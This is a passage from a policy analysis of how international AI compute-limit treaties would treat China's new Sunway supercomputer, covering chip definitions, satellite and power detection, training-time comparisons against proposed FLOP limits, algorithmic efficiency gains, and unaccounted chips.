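On a strict reading, then, it isn't an AI chip. Pilz and colleagues were unsure, because the processors mainly serve as CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in ordinary computers. They included the machine because its chips can do 16-bit arithmetic and it was one of the ten fastest AI supercomputers of its time. Their table of leading systems ranks it first in the world for June 2021, at 5.95 EFLOPS or 6,008 H100-equivalents, so a strict test of chip features would have excluded that year's fastest machine.

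This decision mattered little in a dataset, but in a treaty the same doubt would let a government argue that it had nothing to declare. The next table applies three possible rules to the new Sunway machine and two later Chinese ones.

| Rule | New Sunway machine | LineShine | Sugon 8000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only separate AI accelerators | Excluded | Excluded | Counted |
| Count chips with matrix circuits and HBM | Excluded | Counted | Probably counted |
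| Count any site with a 16-bit peak above 1 EFLOPS | Counted | Counted | Counted |

Koopmanschap and Barten use the narrowest scope in their own analysis, which covers only AI accelerators, and they leave open whether CPUs could also be used to break an agreement. BaGuaLu is strong evidence that they could. It ran on processors that Pilz and colleagues regard mainly as CPUs, and at its best speed it would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in ten days.

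An agreement might leave out older and general-purpose chips because they have no built-in security features for inspectors to use. Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring to keep working as limits fall partly because they exclude these chips. If an agreement covers the SW26010-Pro, the parties need methods that work from outside the chip, and it is not yet known whether these can handle every case.

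Under a rule based on total 16-bit capacity, the parties would add up the peak speeds of all processors that share a site and a fast network, so they would no longer need to argue about how the processors are labelled. The American export restrictions of October 2022 already include a rule of this type, which defines a supercomputer by its speed and physical volume.

A capacity rule with a low limit would cover a great deal of ordinary computing. The MIRI draft sets its limit at 16 H100-equivalents, or about 16 PFLOPS. If a server processor has a 16-bit peak of 10 TFLOPS, about 1,600 of them reach that limit, and many commercial data centres have more. A limit of 1 EFLOPS would correspond to 100,000 processors and exempt nearly everything except supercomputers, AI clusters and very large cloud data centres. Negotiators could exempt sites with slow networks, which are poorly suited to training,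 but Pilz and colleagues note that an owner can usually upgrade a network for 10 to 20 percent of the system's cost. The exemption would therefore need regular checks.

The limit should also be a fixed number. The dataset includes machines with at least 1 percent of the leading system's speed at the time, which makes sense for studying trends. But Pilz and colleagues projected a leading system of 500 EFLOPS for June 2026, and 1 percent of that is 5 EFLOPS. A new machine as fast as Sunway's would now barely qualify, even though bigger clusters elsewhere don't reduce its ability to train a dangerous model.

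### What a verifier could still see

The new Sunway machine needs a building, electricity and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 MW, the power that 10,000 H100s need. The machine would exceed that even if it used only a third of the unconfirmed figure of 35 MW.

Cooling equipment reveals such sites. A 10 MW site typically has rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, though its computers may need only 2,000 square metres of floor. Cooling towers are unusual on buildings that small. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel.

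The 10 MW figure comes from a single open study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that classifies buildings from satellite images. The program found every data centre in the sample above 10 MW and missed every one below. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better, but a government trying to hide a site would make the task harder. If a government did try to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

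The Sunway chip's inefficiency helps a verifier because the machine's power use makes it look more capable than it is. An analyst who saw a 35 MW site and assumed it held modern chips would expect about 35,000 H100s, but the machine's best training speed matches that of only about 3,000 H100s used efficiently.

Power data and images can't show what a building is for. A steady load of 35 MW could come from a supercomputer, but also from a cryptocurrency mine or a factory that runs around the clock. It is still uncertain which city the machine is in. But scientists have published its processor counts and speeds, so the other parties would know it existed and could demand its location when the agreement began.

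Finding out what the machine runs is harder. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would record a cluster's network traffic for inspectors to check later. One advantage for Sunway is that the other parties would not have to trust the Chinese processors. But the approach only works at clusters that a government has declared, and the paper leaves the problem of undeclared clusters to others.

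Baker and colleagues also cover network taps and sensors that estimate how much computing has taken place, and they devote an appendix to non-AI work in AI data centres. The new Sunway machine presents the reverse problem, because most of its declared work is science and an inspector would be looking for AI training within it. Some work is also both science and AI training. Chinese researchers have already used nearly the whole machine to train a neural network for quantum chemistry, which a sensible agreement would presumably allow.

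Some of the machine's work may also be secret, such as the weapons design that Morgan mentions. If so, the government would be unlikely to let foreign inspectors read the programs or rerun them elsewhere, although rerunning part of a declared job is a standard check in these proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility and set aside such questions of sovereignty.

Inspectors could check only how much machine time each job used, but their accounts would have to be very accurate for them to notice a run of 10^24 FLOP. At BaGuaLu's best speed, such a run would take up less than 3 percent of the machine's yearly capacity. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take 27 percent, which would be much harder to miss.

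If the parties couldn't agree on checks, they could shut the machine down. Under the MIRI draft, as Koopmanschap and Barten describe it, hardware that inspectors can't verify must stay off, and inspectors confirm that it does. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, thinks that a treaty signed today would probably mean shutting data centres, because the tools for checking their work aren't ready. Shutting down an AI company's cluster is roughly the purpose of the treaty, but shutting down a scientific supercomputer would also end research that nobody wanted to stop. China could therefore reasonably demand an exemption, which the other side would have good reason to distrust.

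### How does the machine compare with the proposed limits?

Four of the eight proposals give numerical limits: the MIRI draft and those by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre. The limits differ by a factor of 1,000, so the same machine is a serious threat to one agreement and almost irrelevant to another. The table lists the limits, as given by Koopmanschap and Barten, and how long the new Sunway machine would need to reach each one at 1.18 EFLOPS.

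| Limit on one training run | Proposal | Time at BaGuaLu's best speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (monitoring) | MIRI draft | 2.4 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP (ban) | MIRI draft | 10 days |
| 10^25 FLOP (licence) | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 98 days |
| 10^25 FLOP (ban) | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 98 days |
| 10^27 FLOP (ban) | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 27 years |

The MIRI draft has a separate ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Post-training is further training of a pretrained model, and it can add new abilities with far less computation than pretraining. The new Sunway machine could perform 10^23 FLOP in about a day. A team that started from a powerful public model could skip the months of pretraining, although nobody has reported post-training a large language model on this machine.

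Two proposals would also limit the speed of a computer. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence above 10^17 FLOPS and ban anything above 10^19, and Aguirre's limits are ten times higher. The new Sunway machine, with a 16-bit peak of 5.95 × 10^18 FLOPS, would need a licence under both proposals but would not break either ban. LineShine's peak of 1.09 × 10^19 would exceed Miotti and colleagues' ban. The Sunway machine is about 375 times as large as the MIRI draft allows at unmonitored sites.

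Scher and colleagues cite training estimates of 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both of which were near the frontier in 2025. At BaGuaLu's best speed, the Sunway machine could do that much arithmetic in 39 and 49 days, respectively. Both models are well behind the best of 2026, but they are much more capable than any model publicly known to have been trained on the Sunway machine.

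No published run shows that the machine could hold its best test speed for weeks. That probably shouldn't reassure a verifier much, because a government that wanted a covert model badly enough could pay for the engineering, and the run could still be completed at a much lower speed. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 10 days at BaGuaLu's best speed and a little over three months at a tenth of that speed.

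### What if training needs less compute?

Under an agreement, the threat from the Sunway machine would depend on how its compute compares with the amount a dangerous model requires, which has been falling. People usually play down the machine because it's tiny beside commercial clusters such as xAI's Colossus, but under an agreement Colossus would be inspected or switched off.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some models used much less, and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended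 that regulations for large developers apply from 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26.

This worried people who were counting on compute limits. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called it "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. The post singled out Plan A, a proposal that would make developers publish their algorithmic advances. Publishing them is safe only as long as the parties monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another commenter inferred that covert projects would be easier than Plan A's designers had assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

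A third, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. Nesov suggested that if Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and newer methods are three times as efficient, a model of that level would still need 10^26 FLOP. If these guesses are right, the new Sunway machine would need 2.7 years to train such a model, which would be badly out of date by then unless everyone else had stopped.

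Anthropic's figures may understate the compute another team would need for the same result, because the company believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, as IT之家 reports. A team on the Sunway machine would have to obtain comparable methods and then make them run well on a chip with little existing software. It would also need compute for experiments before the final run. The largest industrial systems in the Pilz dataset consistently had about ten times the speed that the largest training runs required, so their owners had plenty of compute left for other work. The Sunway team would have only one machine for both its experiments and the final run.

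Much of this protection could disappear over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The table applies that rate to a model that now needs 10^26 FLOP.

| Years from now | Compute needed | Time on the new Sunway machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 2.7 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 11 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 109 days |
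| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 36 days |

Better algorithms can therefore make an old machine more of a concern without anyone upgrading it. The MIRI draft would restrict research on them for this reason. If that worked, the figures would change much more slowly. But checking what researchers think about is harder than inspecting a building, and a government willing to run a covert training project would probably also fund covert research for it.

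### One known machine or many uncounted chips?

Lifland (2026) notes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any limit on the inputs to AI development can be evaded by doing the prohibited work on compute that nobody effectively monitors. The new Sunway machine would fit that description if an agreement left it out. But its capacity is small compared with that of the modern chips whose locations are not public.

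Pilz and colleagues compared their dataset with an estimate by the market research company IDC of all the 16-bit computing capacity in China. IDC's total for the end of 2024 was 725 EFLOPS, and the dataset contained 146. The missing 579 EFLOPS equals about 97 machines the size of the new Sunway. Most of it is missing for innocent reasons, but a verifier would still have to find it. Companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and some of the chips are in systems too small for the dataset.

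The situation is similar worldwide. Epoch AI did not link 4.5 million chips to a named owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of them, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. If only 1 percent of the remaining chips were H100s in one place, their peak 16-bit performance would be higher than the new Sunway machine's.

Modern chips are also harder to detect than Sunway processors doing the same amount of training, because they use less power. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW, near the limit of what satellites can reliably detect. At 40 percent utilisation, it could perform 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. Sunway nodes drawing the same power would need almost a year at BaGuaLu's best speed per node. Extra production of the SW26010-Pro would therefore be a poor basis for a large covert project, because its electricity use would reveal it long before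 it had much computing power.

A small error in counting Chinese accelerators made on newer processes could hide a large amount of computing power. Suppose that Chinese factories made 200,000 of them in a year, the American estimate of Huawei's maximum for 2025, and that inspectors' records missed 5 percent of them. If the 10,000 missing cards were as fast as those in the CNIS supercomputer, they would have a 16-bit peak of 4.7 EFLOPS. That is about 80 percent of the new Sunway machine's peak, and the cards would use less power and run AI software better.

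That makes factory inspections more valuable than their inclusion in only three of the eight proposals suggests. They would have to cover all large processors, not just those sold for AI, and start from an accurate count of past production. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. This is the main difficulty with Sunway, because the government that would report the machine and its chips to the other parties also controls the organisations that built them. The MIRI draft tries to address this by supporting each country's own intelligence gathering alongside shared inspections.

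The definition of an AI chip will matter more for the next machines than for this one. Like the new Sunway machine, LineShine has only CPUs, but it is better suited to training. If an agreement counted only accelerators, China or any other party could keep building larger CPU-only machines without declaring them. Each would be a well-known scientific facility that is easy to see from orbit, but inspectors would have no right to ask what was being trained there.
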